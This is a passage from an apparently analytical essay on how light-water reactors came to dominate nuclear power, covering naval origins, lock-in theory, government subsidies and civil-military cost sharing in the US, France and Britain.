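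Cowan's 1991 paper, which Liebowitz and Margolis summarise in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), combines the two kinds of learning in one model. Each trial improves the technology and also reduces doubt about its merits. A planner who counts the benefit to later buyers may avoid some mistakes that separate companies would make. But a planner can also get stuck, like a rational gambler who stops playing the better slot machine after a run of bad luck and so never collects the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

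### Rickover's choice

In 1946 the US Navy sent a small group of engineering officers, led by Captain Hyman Rickover, to Oak Ridge in Tennessee to learn from the scientists of the wartime bomb project. Nuclear propulsion was not a priority for the navy. In the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), a submarine officer who worked with the group recalls that in 1947 the navy was putting most of its research into nuclear weapons for aircraft carriers. Rickover bypassed several superiors and obtained a supporting directive from Admiral Chester Nimitz, the chief of naval operations.

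The next step in Cowan's history is the first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, which ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons and made speed more important. A government in a hurry tends to back the reactor nearest to working, even if others show more long-term promise.

Pressurised water suited submarines because the core was small and naval engineers had decades of experience with hot water and steam. Rickover also had personal reasons to avoid risk. According to the officer's foreword, even a small accident would have given his opponents in the navy an excuse to remove him. He ordered completed installations torn out on the mere suspicion of a fault.

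The navy tried one alternative to the pressurised-water reactor. Westinghouse built the pressurised-water reactor for *Nautilus*, which first went to sea in January 1955, while General Electric built a reactor cooled by liquid sodium for another submarine, *Seawolf*. Sodium carries heat very well but reacts violently with water, and *Seawolf*'s steam plant leaked. After less than two years of service, the navy replaced its reactor with a pressurised-water one, giving up on sodium after a single poor result. A sodium leak is also much more alarming in a submerged submarine than in a power station on land, so the trial was weak evidence of which reactor would make the cheapest electricity.

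### From Shippingport to Oyster Creek

Naval reactor technology moved into civilian power after the Eisenhower administration dropped plans for an aircraft-carrier reactor in 1953. The Atomic Energy Commission turned the work into a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and left Rickover in charge. Westinghouse supplied the reactor, and the 60-megawatt station began generating in December 1957. Its electricity cost far more than electricity from coal, but it gave a group of American manufacturers and one power company experience of building and running a light-water plant.

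The commission's civil programme of 1954 covered five designs, including a sodium-cooled reactor with a graphite moderator and a fast breeder, which is designed to make more fissile material than it consumes. Shippingport was by far the largest of the five. DeLeon's comparison of six countries, described earlier, drew on research into weapons development which found that successful projects keep several technical options open until late. The American programme included several designs, but only light water had an operating record at anything near commercial size.

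One of the five was a boiling-water reactor, in which water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine. This type never powered an American submarine. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, did the early work, and General Electric commercialised the design. It is also a light-water reactor, and its designers could draw on much of the same knowledge of fuel and materials, but calling it a submarine reactor would overstate the navy's role.

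The United States then promoted light-water reactors abroad. In 1958 it signed an agreement with Euratom, the atomic energy community that six European countries had just founded. They aimed to build about 1,000 megawatts of American-type reactors in Europe, with American loans and enriched uranium subsidised by the US government. Only three stations were built under the agreement, at Garigliano in Italy, Chooz in France and Gundremmingen in West Germany. All three were light-water plants, and they gave European companies experience of the technology while Britain and France were promoting their own gas-graphite reactors.

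Britain lost both export customers for its Magnox reactor to light-water designs. Italy had a Magnox station, a boiling-water station and a pressurised-water station in operation by the mid-1960s, and Japan started up its Magnox reactor in 1966. Every large reactor that either country built after that was light-water.

The American market opened in December 1963, when Jersey Central Power and Light ordered a boiling-water station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey. General Electric offered it under a fixed-price "turnkey" contract, in which the manufacturer delivers a finished plant and pays for any overrun. Jersey Central expected the station's power to cost less than power from coal. Westinghouse made similar offers. Cowan counted 13 turnkey plants, while the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) counts 14 and reports that both manufacturers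 lost significant sums on them.

The low prices misled later customers. According to the Department of Energy, many power companies underestimated what a reactor would cost and then ordered plants without a fixed price. Companies had ordered most of the plants that now exist before reliable figures were available for the cost of building and running the first commercial ones. The economists Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, recorded 60 completed American reactors in December 1976 and another 146 under construction or on order.

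American power companies committed to well over a hundred plants before they knew what the first few had really cost. They had less to go on than the gambler in the bandit problem, who sees what one pull has paid before choosing the next machine.

### France, Britain and Canada

France abandoned its gas-graphite line in 1969. The CEA, which had developed that line with plutonium production in mind, wanted to keep it. EDF expected light-water reactors to produce cheaper electricity, and EDF prevailed after Charles de Gaulle left office that year. France then built 58 pressurised-water reactors, initially under a Westinghouse licence.

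Britain held out for another decade. In 1965 it chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) to follow Magnox, and the choice went badly. Dungeness B, the first AGR station ordered, did not generate electricity until 1983. In the mid-1970s the government adopted a British design moderated by heavy water, then dropped it. By the end of the decade ministers had accepted the pressurised-water reactor, but Britain has completed only one, Sizewell B, which opened in 1995.

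Canada never switched to light-water reactors. Its scientists had worked with heavy water since the war, when Britain moved a research team to Montreal, and its first large research reactor started up in 1947. Canada had no enrichment plant, so a power reactor that ran on natural uranium suited it. Canadian industry could not easily make the large steel pressure vessel that a light-water plant needs, so the engineers divided the fuel among hundreds of small pressure tubes. Canada developed this design, called CANDU, for electricity and exported it to South Korea, Romania, Argentina and other countries.

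Even Canada's reactor line had military connections. The Montreal laboratory was part of the Allied bomb effort, and Canada later sold plutonium from its research reactors to the United States. But Canada had no weapons programme of its own to shape the design of its power stations.

CANDU suggests that lock-in was strong but not absolute. Canada, a medium-sized country, could bring a different reactor to commercial use with a committed domestic customer, the state power company Ontario Hydro. India later built its own reactors based on the CANDU design, and these make up much of the world's heavy-water fleet. Still, light-water reactors outnumber heavy-water ones by eight to one.

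Cowan counted 101 reactors under construction outside the Soviet Union, 81 of them light-water. The study was published in 1990 but had circulated earlier as working paper 88-33, so the count probably describes the late 1980s. Light water's share of new construction has risen since. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Reactors* lists 52 units under construction in November 2010, all light-water, although it omits a few others, such as India's heavy-water reactors.

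### Was light water the wrong choice?

Cowan's history is persuasive about why light water reactors took the lead, but less persuasive about whether a better reactor lost. Cowan conceded that nobody can prove light water inferior. Rival designs never had the same money, time or number of plants, so their performance reflects an early stage of development. Later writers have been less careful. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a post on the philosophy blog Understanding Society, states as fact that light water blocked designs that were "both safer and more economical". *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents.

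Reactor performance has changed a lot since Cowan wrote. Engineers often compare reactors by load factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. CANDU reactors did well on this measure in the 1980s, partly because they can refuel without shutting down. American plants, nearly all light-water, averaged less than 60 per cent around 1980 but have averaged about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. In 1997 Ontario Hydro decided to take seven CANDU reactors out of service after a review found serious weaknesses in how it ran and maintained them.

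Heavy water would therefore have come out ahead in a comparison of load factors in 1985, and light water in one made twenty years later, which is a good reason to distrust any ranking based on a single decade. American companies achieved their improvement through decades of practice on about a hundred similar plants. In Arthur's model, the popular technology gets that advantage whether or not it is the better design, so the improvement does not prove that light water was better all along.

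The cost record is a problem for both sides. American light-water plants became more expensive, even after inflation, as companies built more of them. According to Atomic Insights, Bupp and Derian partly blamed the industry's decline on its concentration on light water. Atomic Insights also notes that new American orders had dried up five years before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. *Is this the end of the road* describes serious construction problems, delays and overruns in the newest light-water designs too. If experience did not make construction cheaper, a central assumption of the lock-in story looks doubtful, at least for building costs, though the case for learning is much stronger for plant operation.

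The record of other designs gives little support to the idea that a better reactor was passed over. The AGR had more than a decade of state backing and a guaranteed customer, but no other country bought one. The United States tried a helium-cooled reactor with a graphite core at Fort St Vrain in Colorado, and its owner closed it in 1989 after ten years of poor reliability. West Germany closed a similar plant the same year, after only about four years. China has since built another, which entered commercial service in 2023, eleven years after construction began. These were all first or early examples, and Shippingport would also have compared poorly with a coal plant. But after so many attempts, advocates of a particular rival can no longer attribute its failure to the US Navy alone.

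The critics have a stronger argument on safety. The small core that suits a submarine produces a lot of heat in little space. Used fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a light-water reactor loses its cooling, operators have limited time to restore it before the fuel overheats, as it did at Three Mile Island and at Fukushima in 2011. A large graphite core holding the same amount of heat warms up more slowly. This physically links the navy's requirements to a weakness in civil power stations. However, graphite has its own hazards, as the Windscale fire and the Chernobyl explosion showed, and a bigger core usually means a more expensive plant. The critics are right that light water has this drawback, but they haven't shown that another reactor would have been safer at a price power companies would pay.

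Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in is common in any industry. They count a case as a market failure only if a better option was feasible and someone knew it, or could have found out, when the choice was made. This excludes decisions that shaped everything that followed but were as good as the alternatives, and decisions that turned out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. They mention nuclear plants in a footnote, among several alleged examples of lock-in to the wrong product, but do not examine them.

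By that standard, the power companies of the 1960s were more rash than trapped. No one had cost records from a full-size plant of any American type, so they could not have known that a better reactor was available. The Atomic Energy Commission is harder to excuse. It could have paid for large trials of other designs before the rush of orders, and the 20 reactors show why such trials can be worth a loss on the first plant. It is unknowable, in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, whether a trial would have found anything better. Their example is the electric car, because no one can say how good its batteries would be if manufacturers had worked on them since 1900.

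In *Path Dependence* (1998), Liebowitz and Margolis argue that markets have ways of escaping a bad choice. If reactor B would eventually be worth more, its owner can sell the first few at a loss and recover the money later. Buyers can also choose the reactor they expect to be best once many others have it. In the worked example, a single discounted sale of B at the right moment would have let B compete again.

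The turnkey contracts were sales at a loss of this kind, but the companies that could afford them were selling light-water reactors, which were already ahead. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that foresight can also make lock-in worse, since a company that expects later buyers to choose light water has a reason to choose it too.

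Nuclear power was also far from a free market. Governments paid for the research, controlled the enriched uranium and owned many of the utilities that bought reactors. American power companies were mostly regulated monopolies that could hope to recover their costs from electricity users. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that less is known about lock-in outside private markets, where nobody may be able to profit by correcting a mistake. Their scepticism about lock-in therefore applies less strongly to reactors than to video recorders, their preferred example.

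Soviet experience offers a rough check on how much the navy mattered. The Soviet Union had no access to American loans or turnkey offers, and it developed two main power reactors in parallel, the water-graphite RBMK and the pressurised-water VVER. After Chernobyl it started no new RBMK stations, and Russia now builds and exports the VVER. This suggests that pressurised water had advantages for power stations, and that much of its success did not depend on Rickover. The comparison is imperfect because Soviet engineers were also developing pressurised-water reactors for submarines and icebreakers.

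China is the most interesting recent buyer because it has tried so many designs. It bought two CANDU reactors, built its own helium-cooled plant, and has worked on sodium-cooled fast reactors at Xiapu. It still orders pressurised-water reactors in large numbers, and it knows the alternatives too well to have chosen light water out of ignorance. But when it made that choice, light water already had half a century of experience and a worldwide supply industry, so the decision fits Cowan's account and the view that light water is simply better equally well.

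The reactor market, which light-water designs came to dominate, has hardly grown this century. Over the past 20 years, owners retired 106 reactors and started 102, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Plans For New Reactors Worldwide*. With so few orders, the industry has little opportunity to gain experience with a new design, and a company that wants a plant on time will prefer a type that has been built hundreds of times.

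### Military origin and military support

There is strong evidence that the standard power reactor had a military origin. The US Navy paid for the pressurised-water reactor's early development, naval officers supervised the first civil version, and the manufacturers that learned from naval work dominated the American market. Light-water reactors might well have become the standard without this help, since water is cheap and familiar and the Soviet Union chose them too, but it would probably have happened later and against better-developed rivals.

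If lock-in explains light water's success, the industry did not need continuing naval support to keep its lead, and nothing above shows that armed forces keep light water in business today. In the worked example, the navy buys four reactors and leaves, and power companies keep choosing A for as long as the market lasts. Japan, South Korea, West Germany and Sweden all built large light-water fleets without having any nuclear-powered submarines.

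The navy stayed directly involved in American civil nuclear power after the first sale. Rickover's organisation remained responsible for the Shippingport reactor until it closed in 1982, and used it in its last years to test a core that bred new fuel from thorium. By then Shippingport was a small experimental station in an industry with dozens of plants more than ten times its size.

The fuel and core designs of naval and civil reactors have also diverged. American submarines now run on weapon-grade uranium, in cores designed to last the life of the ship, while power stations use low-enriched fuel and regularly replace it in batches. A navy and a power company therefore have little to gain from each other's fuel or core designs today.

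## Who paid for nuclear power

American power companies never paid for the naval research behind the light-water reactor, and they also received public money meant specifically for them. In October 1978, Senator John Melcher asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to total this money. GAO's *Nuclear Power Costs And Subsidies* (1979) put the federal cost of commercial nuclear power at $12.1 billion from 1950 to 1978.

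| Purpose | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Research, development and demonstration | 9.7 |
| Safety regulation (from 1960) | 1.2 |
| Enrichment costs not recovered from customers | 1.2 |
| Total | 12.1 |

The fast breeder, a reactor that American utilities never adopted, received $4.4 billion of the research money. The Department of Energy wanted GAO to exclude this spending because the breeder had no direct connection with the power stations then running. Excluding it reduces the total to $7.7 billion.

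GAO also calculated that nuclear electricity cost the federal government 0.62 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1978, which added about 40 per cent to the 1.5 cents that the utilities themselves spent. The department objected to this calculation too, and with better reason. GAO had charged all of 1978's research spending to that year's electricity, although much of the research was for reactors that did not yet exist. American nuclear stations now generate more electricity in one year than they did from 1976 to 1978 combined, so spreading the research spending over later output makes the subsidy look much smaller.

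GAO traced all commercial nuclear technology, directly or indirectly, to the military programme, but its $12.1 billion figure does not include a value for what was inherited. In the early 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission spent only about 1 per cent of its budget on commercial nuclear research. In the 1953 financial year it committed $204 million to research and development of all kinds, more than any federal body except the Department of Defense. A military project to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, which never got beyond development, cost about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961, according to GAO. By comparison, the government spent $2.6 billion on all civilian reactor development other than the fast breeder in the 29 years to 1978.

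Nuclear power began on the military budget, but civil budgets paid for much of its later development. In 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission began offering utilities free research, training and waivers of fuel-leasing charges if they built demonstration plants. By 1978 commercial nuclear research accounted for 17 per cent of the Department of Energy's budget.

Uranium mining shows how hard it can be to say who benefited. To secure ore for weapons, the commission guaranteed minimum prices for up to ten years and paid a $10,000 bonus for discoveries. By the time it stopped buying in 1971, the country had a mining industry that could supply power stations. But Congress had also protected the miners from cheaper foreign uranium by restricting its enrichment for use in American reactors. Utilities bore part of the cost of that support because they had to buy more expensive fuel.

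### Enrichment plants built for bombs

The largest physical assets that civilian nuclear power inherited from the weapons programme were three enrichment plants, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. The government built them to make uranium for weapons but stopped making highly enriched uranium for that purpose in 1964. By 1979 the plants were selling mainly to utilities at home and abroad, and GAO reported that they could supply about 200 large power stations.

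No private company would have built capacity on that scale in the 1950s for a market that hardly existed. Without the utilities as customers, the government would have had to close the plants or run them well below capacity. The navy also gained from the civil trade, because the plants went on making highly enriched uranium for naval reactors until the early 1990s.

Whether the utilities got their fuel too cheaply depends on what they would have paid otherwise. GAO's *Uranium Enrichment Services Pricing* found no basis for calling the price set in 1967 a subsidy. At the time, the law required "reasonable compensation", and officials had looked at what private owners of the plants might charge. Congress later told the government to recover only its own costs, which left out the taxes, insurance and profit a private supplier would have to cover. GAO valued that gap at $220 million for the financial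 years 1976 to 1978. It added about $1 billion for interest on the government's uranium stock, which customers had not paid either. GAO's *Uranium Enrichment Pricing* (1981) called the policy a subsidy.

A few years later the same programme was losing business, and GAO's *The U.S. Uranium Enrichment Services Program* gave high prices as one of the reasons. European suppliers had entered the market, and demand had grown more slowly than planned. American enrichment cost less than a new private plant in the United States would have charged but more than utilities could find elsewhere, and both are legitimate comparisons for judging whether it was cheap.

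Cleaning up the enrichment sites was another cost, and the price of enrichment did not cover it. GAO's *Cost To Retire Uranium Enrichment Facilities Should Be Included* (1979) cited an official estimate of up to $570 million, or about $1.50 on each unit of enrichment. The work now costs tens of billions of dollars. In 1992 Congress required utilities that had bought enrichment to pay up to $150 million a year, adjusted for inflation, into a cleanup fund of $480 million a year, with taxpayers paying the rest. The cap was a political settlement, since nobody could establish how much of the contamination at a shared plant came from enriching uranium for bombs and how much from enriching it for reactors.

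### Plutonium credits and the cap on liability

Early planners expected nuclear power stations to earn money from plutonium as well as electricity. Britain's 1955 white paper on nuclear power forecast that electricity from its first stations would cost about the same as electricity from coal, after deducting the value of the plutonium in their used fuel. The planners intended the plutonium for future civil reactors, but weapons programmes were the only large buyers at the time.

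The size of such a credit depended heavily on the reactor. In late 1956 the American government announced a price of $12 a gram for plutonium, based on its value as fuel. At that price, the 184 grams a day that one Calder Hall reactor could make in military mode were worth about $2,200. The reactor would generate roughly 1,200 megawatt-hours of electricity in that time, so the credit was nearly 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, a large sum when coal-fired electricity cost well under 1 cent. A large light-water reactor can discharge 290 kilograms of plutonium in a year, worth about $3.5 million at the same price, but it also generates nearly 8 billion kilowatt-hours, so the credit is only about 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour. Plutonium sales could have made a difference to the economics of a Magnox station, but would have made little to those of the light-water plants that American utilities ordered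 in the 1960s.

Those utilities worried more that one serious accident could bankrupt them. Insurers had no record of losses to set premiums from and would cover only $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore added a government indemnity of $500 million and limited total liability for any accident to $560 million. If damages had exceeded that sum, victims would have had no claim on the company for the rest.

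In 1975 Congress began to move the risk to the industry. Each reactor's owner would pay $5 million after an accident at any plant, and private insurers offered $140 million. With 70 licensed reactors, that made $490 million and left the government covering $70 million, a share that would fall to zero at 84 reactors. The arrangement still exists, and the industry's combined cover is now about $16 billion. In 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act, which governs it, to the end of 2065.

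When GAO reported in June 1979, nobody had made a claim on the government under the act. The protection still had value, as fire insurance does to someone whose house never burns down. GAO thought the act had given the industry a needed impetus but said it could not quantify that impetus. The natural measure would be the premium for uncapped cover, which insurers have never quoted. The act was help for a civil industry. Congress passed it so that private companies would own reactors, and the protection did not depend on their supplying anything to the military.

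### France after the oil shock

In 1973 oil supplied about two-fifths of France's electricity, and by early 1974 the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. In March 1974 Pierre Messmer's government approved 13 reactors of 900 megawatts each, which EDF was to order within two years, and many more followed.

France's state-owned utility, EDF, borrowed most of the money to build the country's reactors, while the state controlled its prices and backed its debt. EDF sold bonds in France and abroad, including in the United States, and became one of the world's largest corporate borrowers. Its dollar debts became more expensive to repay when the dollar rose in the early 1980s. Customers repaid the loans over decades through their electricity bills. In 2012 the Cour des comptes, France's public auditor, estimated that building the 58 reactors had cost €96 billion in 2010 money, including interest during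 construction. It estimated that nuclear research since 1957 had cost another €55 billion, much of it from public funds.

French customers paid for most of the reactors, while the state lowered the cost of borrowing and carried the risk. A private company with the same debts and no guarantee would have paid higher interest, and might not have been able to borrow at all. The state's help was a subsidy, but because the state owned the electricity company, it could have given the same help to coal or hydroelectric plants. The programme also came five years after France had given up the reactor type that suited plutonium production, and the military had its own supply of plutonium from Marcoule.

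The United States built military enrichment plants and later sold their output to power companies. In France, civil money supported military enrichment. Eurodif, a civil enrichment plant with Italian, Spanish, Belgian and Iranian partners, began feeding France's military enrichment works in 1979, which let France close part of them. Other countries' electricity industries helped pay for Eurodif, and Iran, then under the Shah, lent $1 billion towards it.

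### Why each side can claim to carry the other

Economies of scope exist when one organisation can make two products for less than two separate organisations would spend. Suppose a country has a pool of nuclear engineers, laboratories and inspectors that costs 50 a year. Its civil plant costs another 100, its military plant costs another 30, and its electricity earns 110. Two separate programmes, each with its own pool, would cost 150 and 80, or 230 in all. Sharing one pool brings the total to 180, a saving of 50.

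On its own, the civil programme would lose 40, so the defence ministry can claim to be supporting the power stations. But if the country is going to have submarines anyway, it must pay for the pool either way. Income from electricity then covers the civil plant's own costs of 100 and contributes 10 to the shared cost, which reduces what defence pays from 80 to 70. On that basis, the energy ministry can claim to be helping pay for the submarines.

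| Comparison | Result | Who seems to carry whom |
|---|---|---|
| Civil programme without a military one | Civil side loses 40 | Military carries civil |
| Military programme without a civil one | Military pays 80 instead of 70 | Civil carries military |
| Both programmes, shared cost split evenly | Civil side loses 15 | Military carries civil |

All three rows describe the same country with the same bills. The economist Gerald Faulhaber proposed a stricter test in 1975. A product receives a cross-subsidy only if its buyers pay less than the cost it adds, and gives one only if they pay more than it would cost to supply them separately. Electricity users here pay 110, more than the 100 they add and less than the 150 a separate nuclear power programme would cost. Defence pays 70, more than the 30 it adds and less than the 80 a separate weapons programme would cost. By this test neither subsidises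 the other, and both gain from sharing.

Now suppose wind farms could supply the same electricity, just as reliably, for 80. Without power reactors, users would pay 80 and defence would pay 80, a total of 160. With them, users pay 110 and defence pays 70, a total of 180. Users pay 30 more but defence saves only 10, so the country as a whole loses 20. An overpriced reactor programme can therefore cost the public far more than it is worth to the navy.

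### Britain's £5 billion

Stirling and Johnstone argue that Britain is in roughly this position. In Stirling and Johnstone (2024), an article for a general audience, they write that "concealed subsidies" make nuclear submarines look affordable while making electricity and climate action more expensive. In their University of York report of March 2024, *Illuminating the "UK Nuclear Complex"*, they estimate an additional cost to the economy of at least £5 billion a year. That total is the sum of three components, only one of which is a transfer to the military.

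Their wording had changed by October 2026. In its summary, their *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026) puts the cost of sustaining Britain's submarine-building base at over £5 billion a year. A 2026 repost of the brief on nuclear-news, an anti-nuclear website, includes a stronger passage, which credits a study with finding "a net flow of value from civil to military nuclear infrastructures" of more than £5 billion a year and calls this a "massive cross-subsidy".

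The York estimate does not support that reading. In the wind farm example, it is the difference between the 30 users lose and the 10 the military gains. If a household pays more for electricity from a new reactor than it would for wind power, most of the extra money goes to builders, equipment makers and lenders. The navy benefits only so far as its own bills fall. A net figure would also have to subtract whatever the civil programme gains from the military one, such as navy-trained engineers who later work in power stations.

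The size of the sum is another reason for doubt. Britain's nuclear stations generated about 41 terawatt-hours in 2024, worth roughly £3 billion at that year's wholesale prices. A flow of £5 billion a year from the civil side would exceed the stations' earnings, so most of it would have to come from taxpayers or surcharges on bills. The National Audit Office reported that the Ministry of Defence expected to spend about £118 billion on its nuclear programme over the ten years from 2023, or nearly £12 billion a year. If the navy were getting £5 billion a year in help, its programme would cost over 40 per cent more without a civil industry. That is possible, but showing it would require evidence about the navy's costs, which an estimate of how much Britain overpays for electricity cannot provide.

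Salisbury CND's *Government spending on nukes* (2025), a local anti-nuclear group's summary of the energy department's accounts, reports that the department spent £5.1 billion of its £8.6 billion on civil nuclear energy in 2024–25. About £3 billion went to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, mostly to deal with old sites, and £1.67 billion went to Sizewell C, a new power station in which the government was buying a stake. The £5.1 billion measures something different from the £5 billion, so it does not confirm that figure.

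Some of the decommissioning money is a clear case of civil budgets paying for military work. The energy department now funds the authority's clean-up of the Windscale Piles, Calder Hall and Chapelcross, which made Britain's weapon-grade plutonium. But this money deals with the legacy of bombs made decades ago and does not help keep a submarine yard in business today.

Stirling and Johnstone's broader argument does not depend on the £5 billion figure. A transfer of a few hundred million pounds a year could still influence ministers, particularly if the money would otherwise have to come from an already overspent defence budget. The York figure is best read as a rough estimate of how much more Britain pays for its whole nuclear commitment than it would for the alternatives. The military's share of that extra cost is still unknown.

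### Was nuclear power ever competitive?

The argument that Britain overpays assumes that reactors cost more than they are worth. Ben Wealer and fellow economists at DIW Berlin, a German research institute, made the strongest general version of that claim in *High-Priced and Dangerous* (2019). They looked at 674 reactors built since 1951 and concluded that private investors had built none of them with their own capital under competitive conditions. They attributed the industry's existence to military interests and state support.

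They also simulated an investment in a new 1,000-megawatt plant thousands of times, drawing the inputs at random from set ranges. Construction costs ranged from €4,000 to €9,000 per kilowatt, electricity prices from €20 to €80 per megawatt-hour, and the cost of capital from 4 to 10 per cent a year. The plant lost money in nearly every run, with an average loss of €4.8 billion.

The historical claim is true, but until the 1990s governments or regulated monopolies built most large power stations of every kind, so few coal plants or dams would pass the same test. GAO made a similar point in 1979, when it warned that other fuels also received subsidies and that these should be counted before comparing nuclear power with them. The absence of competitive investment before 1990 is therefore weak evidence that reactors were a bad buy, and it does not show that the military was paying for them.

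The simulation has held up better, although its inputs were inaccurate. German wholesale prices averaged between about €80 and €95 in each year from 2023 to 2025, at or above the top of DIW's range, which would improve a reactor's finances. But the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost more than $35 billion, including finance, for about 2,200 megawatts, and construction costs in Britain and France have also been very high. For recent Western projects, the higher construction costs have outweighed the higher electricity prices.

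Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus reached a more favourable conclusion in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), which covered 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs fell steeply for the early plants, then rose even more steeply from the late 1960s. Costs rose much more slowly in France and Japan, and fell in South Korea. If they are right, construction costs depend on the country and period, and nuclear plants do not inevitably become more expensive to build.

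Their data measure the "overnight" cost, meaning the price of a plant if builders could finish it in one night and pay no interest. Alexander Gilbert, Benjamin Sovacool, Johnstone and Stirling objected in 2017 that this leaves out much of the financial risk. With money borrowed at 7 per cent and spent evenly over the construction period, a plant with an overnight cost of £10 billion costs £11.9 billion if it takes five years to build and £15.4 billion if it takes twelve. Critics also distrusted the South Korean figures, which came from the industry and which outsiders could not audit.

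Overnight cost is still the right measure of whether engineers get better at building reactors, which was Lovering and colleagues' main question, but not of whether an investor would make money. Both groups' evidence suggests that nuclear power has been affordable where a state or a protected monopoly built similar plants one after another with cheap capital, as in France and South Korea. It has rarely attracted investors who had to bear the construction risk themselves.

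### Who pays in 2025 and 2026

Governments and electricity customers still carry most of the risk of new reactors in Europe. Britain approved Sizewell C in July 2025 at an expected cost of £38 billion. The government took the largest stake, 44.9 per cent, and a public fund is lending most of the money. Customers are already paying about £1 a month through their household bills, long before the station can produce any electricity. Such a charge reduces interest costs, but it also makes customers share the cost of delays. In March 2025 the French government set out a plan for six new EDF reactors, with a cheap state loan for at least half the construction cost and a guaranteed price of no more than €100 per megawatt-hour in 2024 money.

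In the United States, technology companies have become a new kind of customer for nuclear power. They need large amounts of steady electricity for data centres, and several have signed contracts of about 20 years with the owners of nuclear plants.

| Buyer | Plant and owner | Announced | Megawatts | State of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Three Mile Island 1 (Constellation) | September 2024 | 835 | Closed in 2019, to restart |
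| Meta | Clinton (Constellation) | June 2025 | 1,121 | Running |
| Amazon | Susquehanna (Talen) | June 2025 | Up to 1,920 | Running |
| Google | Duane Arnold (NextEra) | October 2025 | 615 | Closed in 2020, to restart |
| Meta | Perry and Davis-Besse (Vistra) | January 2026 | 2,176 | Running |

These buyers are choosing nuclear electricity for commercial reasons, including their own promises to cut carbon emissions, and not to help maintain nuclear submarines. That counts against the idea that only military interests could keep reactors open. Meta's contract with the Clinton plant starts in 2027, when a state scheme that made Illinois electricity customers subsidise the plant ends, so Meta will in effect take over from them.

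However, all five contracts are for existing plants, which earlier customers and shareholders paid to build. Running an old reactor is cheap compared with building a new one. Even the restart at Three Mile Island has public help, a $1 billion loan that the Department of Energy announced in November 2025.

Technology companies have been more cautious about new construction. In August 2025 Google and the Tennessee Valley Authority agreed to take electricity from a planned 50-megawatt reactor by the start-up Kairos Power, a small fraction of a normal plant's size. Meta's agreements of January 2026 also included funding towards new reactors from TerraPower, a company that Bill Gates founded. TerraPower's first plant, in Wyoming, uses liquid sodium as its coolant, as *Seawolf* did. The Department of Energy has agreed to pay up to half the plant's cost, as much as $2 billion.

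## What government and industry documents say about shared skills and suppliers

Accounts of Britain's spending on nuclear power do not record why ministers keep choosing it. In *Understanding the Intensity of UK Policy Commitments to Nuclear Power*, Cox, Johnstone and Stirling (2016) argued that ministers do so partly to preserve the submarine industry. Stirling and Johnstone later extended this argument to other countries. Britain deploys its own warheads only on nuclear-powered submarines, so if it could no longer build these submarines, it would have to buy them from an ally or find another way to carry its deterrent.

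The three researchers, from the University of Sussex, started from a puzzle. In 2016 the government was planning up to 16 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity, the equivalent of five stations the size of Hinkley Point C. They knew of no other liberalised electricity market with as much support for nuclear power in proportion to its size. Investors worldwide were putting about $20 billion a year into new reactors and $250 billion into renewables. Lobbying by a successful industry did not seem to explain Britain's enthusiasm either, because Germany had a larger and more successful nuclear industry and had decided to close its reactors. (Germany also had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and a Green party in government when it first made that decision, so the comparison is not as telling as it looks.)

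Cox and colleagues checked several explanations against policy documents, parliamentary inquiries and interviews. They thought that official energy reasoning, the power of an established industry and the influence of particular people probably all played some part, but they found it difficult to account fully for the strength of the commitment without the submarines. They described a "deep incumbency complex" rather than a conspiracy, with officials, companies and military planners sharing assumptions and pushing in the same direction without anyone directing them.

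That claim is moderate but hard to disprove, because the lack of a plan or instruction does not count against it. Researchers can still check whether records of energy decisions cite military needs, and whether governments acted as though those needs mattered.

### The change of policy between 2003 and 2008

In February 2003 the UK government's white paper *Our energy future* set a long-term goal of cutting carbon emissions by 60 per cent. Patricia Hewitt, the trade and industry secretary, told Parliament that the economics of nuclear power made it "an unattractive option" (Hansard, 2003). She proposed no new stations but did not rule them out, in case Britain needed them to meet its carbon targets. The energy minister, Brian Wilson, a long-standing supporter of the industry, pointed out that companies were free to build stations but were not queuing up to do so, according to Nuclear Engineering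 International.

*The Nuclear Energy Option in the UK*, a UK Parliament briefing for MPs from December 2003, summed up the policy as "to keep the option open". It covered the country's nuclear knowledge base as well as reactor designs and costs. Energy specialists therefore had reason to worry about losing nuclear skills, whatever happened to the submarines.

The government had changed its mind within five years. Cox and colleagues consider the timing very important because military planners were unusually active in the same period.

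| Year | Power stations | Submarines |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | White paper proposes no new nuclear stations | American engineers join the delayed Astute programme |
| 2005 | Tony Blair announces an energy review | RAND publishes a study of the submarine industry |
| 2006 | The review backs new nuclear stations | Government proposes to replace the Trident submarines |
| 2007 | Government consults again after a judge finds the first consultation unfair | Parliament votes for the replacement |
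| 2008 | Government invites companies to build | National Audit Office examines the replacement programme |

The main military document from before the reversal is RAND's *The United Kingdom’s Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005). The Ministry of Defence was worried about the future of its submarine suppliers and asked RAND how to preserve design skills and schedule production. RAND recommended fixing the construction schedule as early as possible, keeping a core of designers employed when work was short, and moving towards collaboration with other countries.

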